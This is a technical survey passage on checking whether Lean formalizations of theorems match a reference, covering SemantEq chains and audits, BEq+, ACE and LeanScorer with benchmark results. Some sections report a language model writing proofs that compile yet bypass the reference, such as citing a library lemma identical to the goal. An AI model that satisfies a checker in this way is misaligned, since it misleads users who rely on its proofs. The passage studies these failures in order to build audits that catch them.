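Logical rearrangement covers reordering, De Morgan's laws, double negation and similar moves. In one pair from a topology textbook, the reference requires a set V that is open, contains x, has a compact closure, and has its closure inside U. The candidate lists the same four properties in another order, so rearrangement alone is enough to prove them equivalent. For every atom, there must also be some case where changing its truth value changes the truth value of the whole formula. Without that condition, `A ∧ ¬A ∧ B` would count as a rearrangement of `B ∧ ¬B ∧ A`, because both have the same atoms and are always false.

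A bridge is a library theorem, other than a law of pure logic, whose conclusion is an equation or a biconditional. Commutativity of addition is a bridge, so one step turns x + y = z into y + x = z. A bridge may have hypotheses. For example, a/a = 1 requires a ≠ 0, so a chain may use it only where a ≠ 0 follows from the library and the surrounding hypotheses.

A change of variables either adds a variable or fills one in. Combined with bridges, it can move a claim from one type to another. Section by section through the earlier pair about natural numbers and nonnegative integers, the chain runs as follows, with `↑n` again standing for n converted to an integer:

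```
∀ n : ℕ, P ↑n
∀ w : {z : ℤ // 0 ≤ z}, ∀ n : ℕ, P ↑n    add w, a nonnegative integer
∀ w, P ↑(w.val.toNat)                    fill in n with w.val.toNat
∀ w, P w.val                             bridge Int.toNat_of_nonneg
∀ z : ℤ, ∀ h : 0 ≤ z, P (⟨z, h⟩.val)     bridge Subtype.forall
∀ z : ℤ, 0 ≤ z → P z                     unfold the definition
```

The reverse direction needs two other bridges, because a step is not allowed to introduce a term that contains a library proof, and the term needed here would have to contain a proof that `↑n` is nonnegative. A step may also fill in a structure, such as a topology or an order, only if the statement already includes it.

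Structural weakening makes a statement weaker by pure logic. One such step turns version 3 of the extreme value theorem into version 1 by adding the hypothesis `K.Nonempty`. The first three weakening rules apply only where weakening a part also weakens the whole. For instance, they can't drop a conjunct from a hypothesis, because that would make the statement stronger.

### A chain in each direction

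Statements P and Q are SemantEq when a finite chain of these steps leads from P to Q and another leads from Q to P. For versions 1 and 2, each chain has one step, which uses the bridge `Set.nonempty_iff_ne_empty` to replace `K.Nonempty` with `K ≠ ∅` or the reverse. Neither step changes the claim about the maximum.

SemantEq implies provable equivalence because every step in a chain is a valid implication. Rearrangement and bridge rewriting replace part of a statement with something equivalent in that place. Adding an unused variable, filling in a variable and weakening are also valid implications. Composing the steps of a chain from P to Q therefore proves P → Q, and the other chain proves Q → P. SemantEq cannot hold between versions 1 and 3, because version 1 is true and version 3 is false, so no chain can lead from 1 to 3, whatever the library contains.

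The converse fails. Li and colleagues show this for chains without bridges by comparing "0 ≤ x for every natural number x" with the same claim joined to "x = x for every natural number x". Both are theorems, so they are provably equivalent. But a chain without bridges uses only logic, so it would still be valid if the symbols meant something else. Suppose ≤ held between any two numbers and = held between none, not even between a number and itself. Then the shorter statement would be true and the longer one false, so no such chain leads from the shorter to the longer. (The proof treats Lean statements as formulas of ordinary first-order logic, so it doesn't cover everything that Lean's richer language allows.)

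The same argument separates versions 1 and 4. If we interpret "real number" as "natural number" and count every set as compact and every function as continuous, version 4 remains true, since x can equal y, but version 1 becomes false, because the function f(x) = x has no maximum on the set of all natural numbers. We therefore can't get from version 4 to version 1 by logic alone, and any chain between them would need bridges to supply the missing content.

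Yu and colleagues propose structure-aware equivalence, which pairs up the variables of two statements and requires their hypotheses to be equivalent. Their conclusions must also be equivalent, and the proof of that can't use the hypotheses. This criterion rejects version 4 because the two conclusions differ for some K and f. It also rejects some harmless changes that SemantEq allows. For example, P → Q doesn't match its contrapositive ¬Q → ¬P, and a < b doesn't match a + 1 < b + 1, although a single library biconditional connects the two inequalities.

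### A search with four audits

Li and colleagues built two programs around the relation. SemantEq-Eval searches for the chains itself, without a language model. It accepts a pair at once if the statements are the same up to renaming and unfolding. Otherwise it tries each direction in five stages, from cheap to expensive:

1. Apply the antecedent directly to the goal.
2. Rewrite both statements into a standard form, using a fixed set of logical identities and lemmas about conversions between number types, and try again.
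3. Take both statements apart into their logical components and match the pieces.
4. In the last two stages, collect up to forty bridges that match parts of the two statements, and rewrite with them one at a time.

The stages that need little compute settle about three-quarters of all directions. They call Lean's simplifier, rewriter and backward search. The program controls which lemmas these tools may use but not how they assemble a proof, so four audits determine whether a direction counts.

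The relevance audit runs before the search. It splits the goal into parts, sets aside any already in the antecedent, and tries to prove each of the others without the antecedent, using the same procedures as the search. If it can prove any of them, the program rejects that direction. For example, suppose the reference is "√2 is irrational" and the candidate adds "and 2 + 2 = 4". The candidate fails because the added part can be proved without the reference.

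This kind of test works only with a weak prover. The prover here is deliberately weak, since it may use little beyond logic and bridges.

Proof-term grading checks every library fact in the finished proof, including facts inside lemmas that a tactic generated. A proof may use only the antecedent, rules of logic, bridges, a few related kinds of fact, and sixteen basic facts about numbers, such as 2 ≠ 0. A proof of version 1 from version 4 would have to show that a maximum exists, most simply by citing the extreme value theorem (`IsCompact.exists_isMaxOn` in Mathlib). That theorem's conclusion is an existence claim, not an equation or a biconditional, so a proof that cites it fails.

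The explosion check rejects proofs that derive a contradiction and then conclude the goal from it. One test pair is "some natural number is both even and not even" and "some real number is both zero and nonzero". Each implies the other only because both are contradictory, so the program rejects the proofs in both directions. It still allows proofs that establish a negation by deriving a contradiction from the statement being negated.

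In the last check, the program repeats each successful transformation without the antecedent and discards the result if it can still prove the goal.

### The search against BEq+

Of the 1,452 pairs in the test split of ProofNetVerif, 1,303 type-checked in the Lean version that Li and colleagues used. They ran both checks on these pairs and scored the checks against the published labels and against their own revision of those labels.

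| Labels | Check | Equivalent pairs accepted | Non-equivalent pairs accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | SemantEq-Eval | 242 of 471 | 0 of 832 | 100% | 51.4% |
| Published | BEq+ | 230 of 471 | 8 of 832 | 96.6% | 48.8% |
| Revised | SemantEq-Eval | 242 of 369 | 0 of 934 | 100% | 65.6% |
| Revised | BEq+ | 228 of 369 | 10 of 934 | 95.8% | 61.8% |

SemantEq-Eval does best on both measures, though it leads in recall by only 12 or 14 pairs. It made no errors in 242 acceptances, so its true error rate on pairs like these is probably below about 1.2%.

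ProofNetVerif contains few of the pairs that are hardest for a two-way check, so Li and colleagues assembled 100 non-equivalent pairs to test the audits. Fifty come from that benchmark, including all ten that BEq+ had wrongly accepted. They wrote the other 50 in four classes, choosing added claims and partner statements that were easy to prove from the library. In the "neighbouring theorem" class, Lagrange's theorem about finite groups might be paired with Cauchy's. The table shows the number of wrong acceptances.

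| Kind of pair | BEq+ | SemantEq-Eval | Without relevance | Without proof-term grading | Without explosion check | Without replay | Without all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra claim (18) | 18 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Neighbouring theorem (14) | 9 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Unrelated true fact (14) | 13 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Contradictory hypotheses (4) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
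| Benchmark pairs (50) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total (100) | 54 | 0 | 19 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 35 |

Most of the pairs that the audits reject fail the relevance audit, nearly all because of extra claims. Removing all four audits admits 35 pairs, three more than the total from removing each one separately, so the audits overlap slightly. Without the audits, the search still rejects 65 pairs, including 20 that BEq+ accepts, so the search's restricted steps also cause some rejections.

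The total of 54 for BEq+ is weak evidence of how often it fails in practice, since the researchers chose the pairs to expose such failures. The zero for SemantEq-Eval also calls for caution, because they built the classes from failures they already knew about and designed the audits to catch them. The table would not include a kind of false acceptance that nobody had thought of.

### Why more computing time adds so little

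On a set of 407 equivalent pairs (the 369 above and 38 from other sources), SemantEq-Eval accepted 266, or 65.4%, at its default settings. Li and colleagues then let it chain more rewrites, try more bridges at each step, and keep more intermediate statements. Doubling the number of bridges added two pairs, and allowing a second rewrite added one. Eight stronger configurations added no pairs. In total, SemantEq-Eval accepted at most three more pairs, while processor time rose from 3.45 hours to 30.67.

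The missed pairs need steps that the search can't take at any budget, such as building a new object or proving a bridge that the library lacks. The search can meet a bridge's hypotheses using only the statement's own assumptions, a fixed set of rewrites and the sixteen number facts. Extra time lets it try more combinations of the same steps. The median stayed at two seconds per pair in every configuration because the extra hours went to pairs that failed anyway.

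BEq+ may be the better choice when each pair is limited to less than about 15 seconds, because it had the higher recall under that limit.

### Separating the writing of a proof from its acceptance

A language model can build objects and prove missing lemmas, but it can also bring in content from any source. Li and colleagues therefore let a model write the proofs and wrote a separate program, SemantEq-ProofAudit, to check whether each proof counts as evidence of the same meaning.

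The model was GPT-5.6 Sol. It received 511 pairs that people had originally labelled equivalent or that the researchers had written as equivalent. After their review, 407 kept that label and 104 became non-equivalent. For every pair, the model wrote a proof in each direction under four different prompts:

- The expedient prompt asked for the shortest proof that compiles and told the model it could leave the antecedent unused.
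- The unrestricted prompt asked only for a correct proof.
- The faithful prompt asked for every part of the goal to come from the antecedent, with library lemmas used only to rephrase.
- The rewrite prompt added a request to proceed by rewriting wherever possible.

Under the expedient prompt, both directions compiled for 43 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs, and under the unrestricted prompt for 45.

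The auditor gives each position in a proof term one of three roles. The earlier proof of version 2 from version 1 contains all three:

```
have h : K.Nonempty := Set.nonempty_iff_ne_empty.mpr hne
exact thm_P K f hK h hf
```

Applying `thm_P` produces the goal, so this step belongs to what Li and colleagues call the goal derivation. In that derivation, the auditor allows only the antecedent, rules of logic, and bridges that convert one formula into another. The proofs `hK`, `h` and `hf` are arguments to the antecedent, and the lemma `Set.nonempty_iff_ne_empty` justifies converting `hne` into `h`. The auditor is less strict about library facts used in arguments to the antecedent or to justify conversions.

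A bridge still fails if it states part of the goal outright. In one example, the reference states that the centre of a product of two groups is isomorphic to the product of their centres, while the candidate states that the two are equal as sets. (The centre of a group consists of the elements that commute with every element of the group.) The model's proof of the candidate extracted the isomorphism from the reference but never used it, then cited `Set.center_prod`, a library equation identical to the candidate. The auditor rejected the proof both because it didn't use the reference and because of how it used the equation.

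It isn't enough to require that the antecedent be necessary to the proof. In the exercise from Rudin about lower and upper bounds, the reference covers all partial orders and the candidate only linear ones. The model still derived the reference from the candidate, by applying the candidate to propositions instead of elements of the partial order. Lean can treat propositions as a linear order in which P ≤ Q means "P implies Q". The model chose a set containing one proposition, with `True` as its lower bound and "x ≤ y" as its upper bound. The candidate then yields "`True` implies x ≤ y", which is the goal. Deleting the candidate would break this derivation, but the arguments supplied to the candidate already contain a complete proof that x ≤ y. The auditor rejected the derivation because the reference never mentions the type of propositions. In general, the auditor requires the objects supplied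 to the antecedent to come from the goal.

| Source of the proofs | Equivalent pairs accepted (of 407) | Non-equivalent pairs accepted (of 104) | Non-equivalent pairs with one direction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | 245 | 2 | 26 |
| SemantEq-Eval | 266 | 0 | 34 |
| Model, expedient prompt, audited | 309 | 0 | 49 |
| Model, unrestricted prompt, audited | 322 | 0 | 57 |
| Model, faithful prompt, audited | 330 | 0 | 67 |
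| Model, rewrite prompt, audited | 329 | 0 | 70 |

The best prompt raised recall to 81.1%, compared with 65.4% for the search. Even the expedient prompt produced acceptable proofs for 309 pairs, probably because the shortest proof often cites the antecedent when two statements are rewordings of each other. Together, the search and the model under the faithful prompt covered 341 pairs, or 83.8%.

An accepted proof in only one direction is also useful, because it shows which statement is stronger and that the other is a special case or weakening of it.

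Under the faithful prompt, 77 equivalent pairs were not accepted. For 57 of them, the auditor had refused a compiled proof in at least one direction. The other 20 lacked a proof that compiled, and a stronger model could recover most of these. It could recover the 57 only if those pairs have proofs that satisfy the rules. Some of them probably do, since the model had only one session per pair and prompt and never saw the auditor's reasons for refusing a proof.

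### Do library equations preserve meaning?

SemantEq depends on the assumption that when a well-developed library states an equation or a biconditional, rewriting with it changes a statement's form but not its claim. Li and colleagues concede that this doesn't always hold for Mathlib. The assumption is reasonable for `K.Nonempty ↔ K ≠ ∅`, but many substantial theorems are also biconditionals.

*Wilson's theorem*, a page of Mathlib's documentation, states the theorem as a biconditional: for n ≠ 1, n is prime exactly when (n − 1)! is congruent to −1 modulo n. This makes the theorem a bridge, so a candidate may replace "n is prime" with the factorial condition and still count as the same statement. Making that replacement in Wilson's theorem itself produces the tautology "(n − 1)! is congruent to −1 modulo n exactly when (n − 1)! is congruent to −1 modulo n". The step is reversible, so Wilson's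 theorem is by definition SemantEq to a tautology, and so is every other bridge.

SemantEq-Eval should reject this pair, because its relevance audit can prove Wilson's theorem with the same bridge and without the antecedent. But for the same reason, it may also reject faithful rewordings of the theorem. Such an audit doesn't help with open problems. If a library stated Robin's result about the Riemann Hypothesis as a biconditional, one step would prove the hypothesis equivalent to his inequality, and the audit would not flag the proof, because neither side has a known proof on its own.

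A bridge with hypotheses can reconnect theorems that have nothing to do with each other, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A constructed example shows how. Let a be any real number that the library proves to be nonzero, however hard the proof. Suppose the library also states that a/a = 1 whenever a ≠ 0, and that a/a = 1 exactly when a ≠ 0. (The second is true in Lean because Lean defines 0/0 as 0.) Then a chain can run:

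```
1 = 1
a / a = 1      first bridge, whose hypothesis the library proves
a ≠ 0          second bridge
```

Both steps are reversible, so "1 = 1" and "a ≠ 0" are SemantEq. The chain uses the hard theorem only in the hypothesis of the first bridge. The same result holds for any other nonzero number b, so "a ≠ 0" and "b ≠ 0" are also equivalent.

The search avoids most of this because it can't use arbitrary library theorems to meet a bridge's hypotheses. The auditor allows any library fact inside the justification of a rewrite, since it can't yet distinguish a proof of a bridge's hypothesis from other content there. It has other checks and should reject this chain, because it doesn't count a use of the antecedent that passes through an equation such as 1 = 1. Still, the low rate of false acceptances comes from the programs' extra rules as much as from the relation. Unlike a stronger prover,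 a larger library changes the relation, because every new equation or biconditional becomes a permitted step.

The auditor also allows a proof to use a library fact to prove a hypothesis of the antecedent. For example, the antecedent may assume that the identity function is continuous when the goal doesn't mention it. Refusing library facts like this one, which don't depend on the goal's hypotheses, lowered the best result from 330 pairs to 323. Refusing every library fact used this way lowered it to 303. So the extra recall over the search doesn't depend mainly on this allowance.

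### How far the labels support the results

Neither the search nor the auditor accepted any non-equivalent test pairs, but the evidence for the search is much stronger. The search's score under the published labels covers 832 non-equivalent pairs that other people had labelled before SemantEq existed.

The auditor's score covers only the 104 pairs that Li and colleagues themselves relabelled or withdrew. Of these, 88 came up for review partly because the auditor had not certified both directions. A pair that the auditor had wrongly certified in both directions could not have entered the 104 by that route, so the auditor was guaranteed to have no false acceptances among these 88. The remaining pairs, about 15, are roughly an independent test. With no errors on 15 pairs, the true rate of false acceptance on close variants could still be nearly one in five. Running the model and the auditor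 on the 832 published negatives would be a better test, but the published experiments don't include it.

The search made at least one known false acceptance, on the validation split of ProofNetVerif. The researchers did not score that split, so the rate there is unknown. The candidate assumes an order on a topological space but never uses the order in its conclusion. To derive the reference from the candidate, Lean's automation supplied an order that can be defined from the topology, a step that the restriction on structures is meant to forbid. The auditor rejects the same proof. The error is mild because the order is only a preorder, which every set has, so the extra assumption excludes nothing.

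One label change shows how much the scores depend on the researchers' standard. In the 1983 olympiad problem, the reference puts positivity into the type of f. A language model, working only from the English text, wrote a candidate about functions on all the reals. The candidate states that f(x) = 1/x for every positive x if and only if f is positive at positive inputs, satisfies the equation and tends to zero. A hand-written Lean proof shows that the two statements are equivalent, and a strong language model also judged them equivalent.

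The auditor rejected every proof. After four rounds of revision, one fault remained. The candidate asserts that the solution is positive, while the reference doesn't need to because the type guarantees it. Li and colleagues concluded that the statements make different claims and relabelled the pair. When they moved positivity into a hypothesis, the auditor accepted the proofs in both directions. Many readers would call the original candidate a good translation of the problem, and by their standard the auditor's rejection was a false negative.

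## Can a program prove that two formalizations differ?

A two-way proof check can certify that two statements, P and Q, are equivalent, but a failed search for a proof doesn't show that they differ. To certify a difference, a program has to prove it, which under provable equivalence means proving ¬(P ↔ Q).

Such a proof requires one statement to be true and the other false. Versions 1 and 4 of the extreme value theorem are both true, so no prover can show that they are inequivalent in this sense. Version 3 is easier to distinguish from them because it is false.

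### Refuting one of the statements

Version 3 omits the condition that K is nonempty, so the empty set is a counterexample. The refutation in Lean is short (again an untested illustration):

```
theorem not_thm_3 : ¬ ∀ (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ),
    IsCompact K → ContinuousOn f K →
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  intro h
  obtain ⟨x, hx, _⟩ :=
    h ∅ (fun _ => 0) isCompact_empty (continuousOn_empty _)
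  simp at hx
```

The `intro` line assumes version 3 under the name `h`. The `obtain` step applies `h` to the empty set and the constant function 0, using the library facts that the empty set is compact and that every function is continuous on it. This gives a point x and a hypothesis `hx` that x belongs to the empty set. The simplifier reduces `hx` to a contradiction, so version 3 is false. Mathlib contains a proof of version 1, so versions 1 and 3 are not equivalent.

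Refuting the candidate does not by itself prove that it differs from the reference. If the reference had the same omission, both statements would be false and therefore equivalent. For an open problem, nobody knows whether the reference is true, so either the two statements differ, which is much more likely, or the refutation has disproved the conjecture.

Mohammad and Sheikh point out that tests on concrete instances catch false statements but can't distinguish the intended statement from a different one that is also true. Their method uses Lean to test implications between the candidate and a series of simpler statements. It records "?" when Lean neither proves nor refutes an implication within 30 seconds. They estimate that this happens for about 7% of the implications that do have a proof within that limit, so even a check built from simple implications needs an "undecided" result.

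### What one proved direction shows

A program often proves that one version implies another but fails to prove the converse. For example, the earlier one-line proof of version 1 from version 3 shows that version 3 is at least as strong. A failed search for a proof of version 3 from version 1 doesn't establish whether version 3 is strictly stronger. The counterexample establishes that it is, because version 1 is true and version 3 is false, so version 1 cannot imply version 3.

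Jana and colleagues, whose training reward gives half credit for a proof in only one direction, describe such a result as showing that the candidate is weaker or stronger than the reference. It shows only that the candidate is *at most* or *at least* as strong, since the missing proof may exist. Of the 407 equivalent pairs that Li and colleagues gave to a language model, their auditor certified exactly one direction for 50 under the faithful prompt, about one in eight. It did so for 67 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. A one-sided result is some evidence of a real difference, but weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because the researchers selected most of the 104 partly for lacking a certificate in both directions.

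A one-way proof also doesn't show relative strength if the prover could have reached the goal without the antecedent. When the proof is informative, its direction can matter more than full equivalence. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, distinguish two uses of a formalized requirement. A company that enforces the formula on its own systems needs it to be at least as strong as the requirement, or violations will get through. A customer who assumes the formula holds for someone else's system needs it to claim no more than the requirement guarantees.

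Similarly, the risk of using a stronger version of a theorem depends on whether it is proved or assumed. Proving a candidate that is stronger than the reference is safe, because the reference then follows. If the candidate is false, like version 3, the only harm is the time wasted trying to prove it. But if someone *assumes* version 3 to prove other results, they can derive any statement, true or false, because version 3 is false.

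### Comparing the parts

Showing that versions 1 and 4 differ requires a relation under which two theorems can be inequivalent, such as Yu and colleagues' structure-aware equivalence. It compares one theorem's premises with the other's, and does the same for their conclusions. Premises and conclusions contain variables, so a counterexample can show that they differ even when both theorems are true.

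The comparison starts by rewriting each statement in a normal form:

```
Q₁ (x₁ : A₁) … Qₙ (xₙ : Aₙ),  H₁ → … → Hₘ → C
```

Each Q is ∀ or ∃, each A is the type of a variable, the H's are the premises, and C is the conclusion. For instance, `∀ x : ℕ, ∃ y : ℕ, x > 0 → x < y` has the quantified variables x and y, the premise x > 0, and the conclusion x < y.

The next step is to match the variables of the two statements. A matching is admissible under four conditions:

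- Every variable has exactly one partner.
- Partners have compatible types.
- A variable whose type depends on another variable still comes after it.
- Partners have the same quantifier, and variables change places only if they are independent and belong to the same unbroken run of ∀'s or ∃'s.

So `∀ x, ∀ y` can match `∀ y, ∀ x`, but `∀ x, ∃ y` can never match `∃ y, ∀ x`.

For statements with premises, two biconditionals must be provable under a single admissible matching. One connects the combined premises of the two statements, and the other connects their conclusions. Both must hold for all values of the variables, and neither proof may assume the premises. Yu and colleagues give this example:

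```
T    ∀ x y : ℕ, x > 0 → x + y > 0
T'   ∀ a b : ℕ, b > 0 → a + b > 0
```

The matching maps x to b and y to a. Both premises become b > 0. The conclusions become b + a > 0 and a + b > 0, which are equivalent because addition is commutative. Mapping x to a and y to b would not work, because the premises would be a > 0 and b > 0, and when a = 1 and b = 0 the first is true and the second is false.

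The rule excludes contraposition. "If n is even, then n² is even" and "if n² is odd, then n is odd" are contrapositives, but for n = 2 the first premise holds and the second fails. The rule also excludes rewriting "P implies Q" as "P implies P ∧ Q". The conclusions Q and P ∧ Q agree whenever P holds, but the rule doesn't allow assuming P when comparing them.

That restriction also catches the extra claims that BEq+ lets through. An earlier candidate for the extreme value theorem added the conclusion that K is closed. If K is the open interval from 0 to 1 and f is constant, f has a maximum on K but K is not closed, so the two conclusions disagree and the pair is inequivalent. Redundant premises pass because the comparison takes all the premises together. For example, one ProofNetVerif candidate about groups with 1,365 elements adds the premises that the group has at least 2 elements and more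 than 3, both of which already follow.

A statement without premises consists only of its conclusion, so a biconditional between conclusions would again make any two theorems equivalent. Structure-aware equivalence instead compares the relations in the conclusions and the expressions on either side of them. Both conclusions must have the same "and", "or" and "if and only if" structure, although parts joined by "and" or "or" can come in any order. Two basic relations match if they are the same and their left sides are provably equal, as are their right sides. They also match if one is the reverse of the other, as < is of >, and the left side of each is provably equal to the right side of the other. So a < b matches b > a, and x + y = z matches y + x = z. But a < b does not match a + 1 < b + 1, because a and a + 1 are not equal.

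This rule reliably separates theorems about different types of object, but it can count a theorem as equivalent to a triviality when both are algebraic identities about the same type. For example, the commutative law x + y = y + x is structure-aware equivalent to the tautology x + y = x + y, because their left sides are identical and their right sides are provably equal by commutativity. For the same reason, n + 0 = n matches n · 1 = n, since their corresponding sides are provably equal.

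### Three verdicts

Yu and colleagues' checker, ACE (Autoformalization Correctness Evaluator), applies the relation to a reference and a candidate. It puts both statements into normal form, lists the admissible matchings, and uses a prover to try to establish the required equivalences for at least one matching. If the prover succeeds, the verdict is "certified equivalent". If it fails, ACE uses the prover to try to refute the matchings, and reports "certified inequivalent" only if every matching is ruled out. Otherwise, the verdict is "inconclusive".

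Another pair of true statements shows what a negative verdict takes:

```
T    ∀ x y : ℕ, x > 0 → x + y > 0
T''  ∀ a b : ℕ, a > 0 → a + b > b
```

The variables have two possible matchings. If x goes with a and y with b, the premises are the same, but the conclusions a + b > 0 and a + b > b have different truth values when a = 0 and b = 1. If x goes with b and y with a, the premises b > 0 and a > 0 have different truth values at the same values of a and b. Lean can verify both counterexamples, so a program can prove that these two theorems are not structure-aware equivalent, even though they are provably equivalent. If the prover had refuted only one matching, the verdict would have been inconclusive.

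The number of matchings grows quickly, and six interchangeable variables on each side already allow 720. ACE has ten minutes for each pair, and it reports the pair as inconclusive if it cannot list or check all the matchings within its limits. Refuting a matching can also be hard, because if the two statements are about arbitrary groups, the prover may have to construct a particular group where one holds and the other fails.

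ACE reports some pairs of statements as "certified inequivalent" without a Lean proof. It does this when the statements have different numbers of variables, or when only one of them has premises, because no admissible matching then exists. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these verdicts depend on ACE's own code for normalizing statements and listing matchings, which Lean's kernel doesn't check.

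### Results beside a model-based scorer

Yu and colleagues compared ACE with LeanScorer, which uses language models and needs no reference formalization. LeanScorer is part of *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a system that formalizes problems and then proves them. One model splits the English problem into its premises and conclusions. Another compares each of these with the formal statement and rates it a perfect match, a minor inconsistency or a major inconsistency. A formula combines the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. Any major inconsistency makes the score 0, and each additional minor one lowers it by more than the one before.

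With a threshold of 0.6, LeanScorer had 94% precision and 89% recall on formalizations of Chinese university entrance problems. The same model, asked simply to judge each translation, accepted every faithful one but had only 73% precision. *Decompose, Structure, and Repair* (2026) also found that LeanScorer agreed with human labels better than a plain model judge did.

The next table covers three parts of ProofNetVerif: the 787 pairs that Yu and colleagues still judged equivalent after their re-audit, the 340 that they disputed, and the 2,236 originally labelled inequivalent. The last set contains 50 reference statements paired with slightly altered copies. GPT-5.6 Luna proposed the alterations, and people confirmed that each changed the meaning. One replaces "group" with "commutative group" and changes nothing else.

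| Pairs | Evaluator | Equivalent | Inequivalent | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus-equivalent (787) | ACE with Aesop | 56.5% | 31.8% | 11.7% |
| | ACE with GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.6% | 31.9% | 9.5% |
| | LeanScorer | 81.4% | 18.6% | – |
| Disputed (340) | ACE with Aesop | 0.3% | 81.8% | 17.9% |
| | ACE with GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.3% | 83.2% | 16.5% |
| | LeanScorer | 43.8% | 56.2% | – |
| Inequivalent (2,236) | ACE with Aesop | 0.1% | 88.9% | 11.0% |
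| | ACE with GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2% | 90.2% | 9.7% |
| | LeanScorer | 5.1% | 94.9% | – |
| Small edits (50) | ACE with either prover | 0% | 74% | 26% |
| | LeanScorer | 42% | 58% | – |

ACE almost never wrongly accepts a pair. It accepted a few pairs from the inequivalent set, but most of those acceptances are defensible. In one, the reference states that 7x³ + 2 = y³ has no integer solutions, and the candidate doesn't declare y. Lean adds the missing variable automatically, which makes the two statements the same. ACE also rejected all 50 pairs of unrelated theorems, nearly all of which BEq+ had accepted.

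A stronger prover changed ACE's results very little. With GPT-5.6 Luna in place of Aesop, ACE certified about 17 more of the consensus pairs as equivalent, and its acceptance rate on the inequivalent pairs rose by only about 0.1 percentage points. BEq+ lost more precision with the same model.

LeanScorer accepted far more of the consensus pairs, but also 21 of the 50 edited statements. Yu and colleagues suggest that its combined score lets the unchanged parts outweigh the altered one. This can't be the full explanation, because one major inconsistency makes the score 0. The model must have rated the altered part as a match or a minor inconsistency, or overlooked it. *Aria* (2025), which describes a formalization system with a scorer adapted from LeanScorer, attributes such errors to the method's reliance on similarity of wording. The list of parts may also contribute, because LeanScorer draws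 it up from the English text and it may have no entry for a restriction that appears only in the candidate.

The disputed set is a less fair test for LeanScorer, which compares each candidate with the English exercise rather than with the reference. People had originally judged these candidates faithful to the English, so LeanScorer was not clearly wrong to accept 43.8% of them.

ACE falsely accepted none of the edited statements, which is encouraging, but with only 50 pairs the true rate of false acceptances could still be around 6%. The 13 inconclusive pairs are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues expect that a stronger prover might resolve some of them, but all three provers they tried left the same share unresolved, including Aristotle, a system built for proving theorems in Lean.

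### What "certified inequivalent" means

ACE certified 31.8% of the 787 consensus pairs (about 250) as inequivalent, although the re-audit had upheld them as equivalent. Yu and colleagues attribute most of these verdicts to rewordings that their equivalence relation deliberately excludes.

One such pair states a theorem about a sequence of open, dense sets G₀, G₁, G₂, … in a complete metric space. The reference has one hypothesis, that each set is open and dense, and concludes that some point x lies in all of them. The candidate splits the hypothesis in two and concludes that the intersection of the sets is nonempty. The claim is the same, but only the reference's normal form contains the variable x, so no admissible matching exists.

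The earlier pair about nilpotent elements fails for a similar reason, even though Lean can verify that its two conditions are the same just by unfolding a name. ACE's version of structure-aware equivalence is therefore looser than definitional equality in some ways and stricter in others.

Mismatches of this kind probably account for most of the 250 verdicts. ACE certified 31.8% to 31.9% of consensus pairs as inequivalent with each of the three provers, as one would expect if the verdicts came mostly from the structural checks and not from proofs.

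"Certified inequivalent" therefore means that no permitted matching makes the corresponding parts equivalent. It doesn't mean that the statements make different claims, let alone that P ↔ Q is false. It is only slightly better evidence of a difference in meaning than a failed search. ACE with Aesop gave its negative verdict to 88.9% of inequivalent pairs and 31.8% of consensus-equivalent ones, a ratio of 2.8. BEq+ failed on 99.9% and 39.3% respectively, a ratio of 2.5. LeanScorer, which provides no proof, rejected inequivalent pairs at about 5 times the rate of consensus-equivalent ones.

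How often a verdict of inequivalence is wrong depends on how many of the candidates are equivalent to their references. Suppose again that an autoformalizer produces 1,000 candidates, of which 900 are equivalent. At the rates in the table, ACE would certify about 286 of the equivalent candidates and 89 of the other 100 as inequivalent, so roughly three in four of its negative verdicts would be wrong. Discarding every candidate with that verdict would remove nearly a third of the equivalent ones.

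ACE's negative verdicts would be more useful if they separated structural mismatches from refutations. A refutation comes with a proof that the corresponding parts disagree, often at specific values that a person can inspect to decide whether the difference matters. A structural mismatch shows only that the two normal forms don't match, and a two-way proof check may still find an acceptable proof of equivalence.

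## How are several formalizations checked against each other without a reference?

For a new paper or set of requirements, nobody has a reference to compare a candidate with. A program can instead sample several candidates for the same source, group those that an equivalence check accepts as the same, and return one from the largest group. The idea comes from self-consistency, a way to improve a language model's answers by asking the same question many times and taking the most common final answer.

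Formal statements have no final answers to compare and, unlike programs, cannot be run on the same inputs to compare their outputs. Two statements of the same claim may not even share a variable name. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024; not the group behind SemantEq), in *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, therefore used proofs of equivalence to count votes among sampled formalizations. On two sets of competition problems, the share of problems with at least one correct GPT-4 formalization was 19.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher with ten samples than with one.

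### Linking candidates in Isabelle

One of their problems asks for the product of 6 and the repeating decimal 0.666…, and gives the answer as 4. GPT-4 produced these four statements, shortened here from Isabelle:

```
1    x = 0.66,     y = 6    →    x * y = 4
2    a = 2/3,      b = 6    →    a * b = 4
3    x = 2/3,      y = 6    →    x * y = 4
4    x = 0.6666,   y = 6    →    x * y = 4
```

Outputs 2 and 3 are correct and differ only in their variable names. Outputs 1 and 4 truncate the decimal, which makes the equation false. Under plain provable equivalence the vote would be tied at two each, because 2 and 3 are both theorems and 1 and 4 are both refutable.

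Li, Wu and colleagues avoid the tie by requiring equivalent premises and equivalent conclusions, much as structure-aware equivalence does. They call this relation "symbolic equivalence". The premises must also be consistent, since any two contradictory sets of premises are equivalent. To check consistency, the program replaces the conclusion with 0 = 1 and tries to prove the resulting statement. If it succeeds, the premises contradict each other.

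The program also has to align the variables, and n variables on each side allow n! pairings. If the conclusion compares numbers, no pairing is necessary. The program moves everything to one side and gives the result a new name, t:

```
P(x, y)  →  f(x, y) = 0

becomes

P(x, y) and t = f(x, y)  →  t = 0
```

The original variables now only help to define t, so only the possible values of t are compared. In outputs 2 and 3, t is 2/3 · 6 − 4 = 0. In output 1 it is −0.04, and in output 4 it is −0.0004. Outputs 2 and 3 therefore form one class, and outputs 1 and 4 each form their own.

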